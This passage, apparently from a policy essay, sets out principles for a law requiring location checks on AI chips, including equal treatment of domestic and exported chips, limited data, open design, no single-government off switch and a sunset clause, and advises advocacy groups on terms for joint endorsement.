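- **Equal treatment.** The checks apply to chips in large American data centres as well as exported ones. If Congress will only start with exports, the law gives a date for including American sites.
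- **Limited data.** A check confirms where a chip is. It doesn't record what the chip computes, and the law lists who may see the result.
- **An open design.** Experts from any country that has to use the device may take it apart and look for hidden functions.
- **No shutdown by one government.** Either the chips have no remote off switch, or several parties have to approve its use.
- **An end date.** The law lapses after three years unless an independent review finds that officials used the data only for the purposes it lists.

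Leadership-first groups may object that equal treatment burdens American companies for China's benefit. The burden should be small if the check reveals only a chip's location, and the US government would learn where its own most valuable chips are. An off switch is harder to agree on, because a group that wants to stop smuggling would like stolen chips to stop working. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any device that both detects violations and punishes them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. A group that insists on an American off switch wants containment more than verification, and the partners should treat that switch as a separate policy and sort it again.

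The groups should also agree in writing on what would end their joint support. For example, they could agree that if an amendment removed the limits on data, both would withdraw their endorsement within a week and publish the reason. A leadership-first group that still liked the amended bill could support it under its own name, but it couldn't tell Congress that people who want a treaty supported it too.
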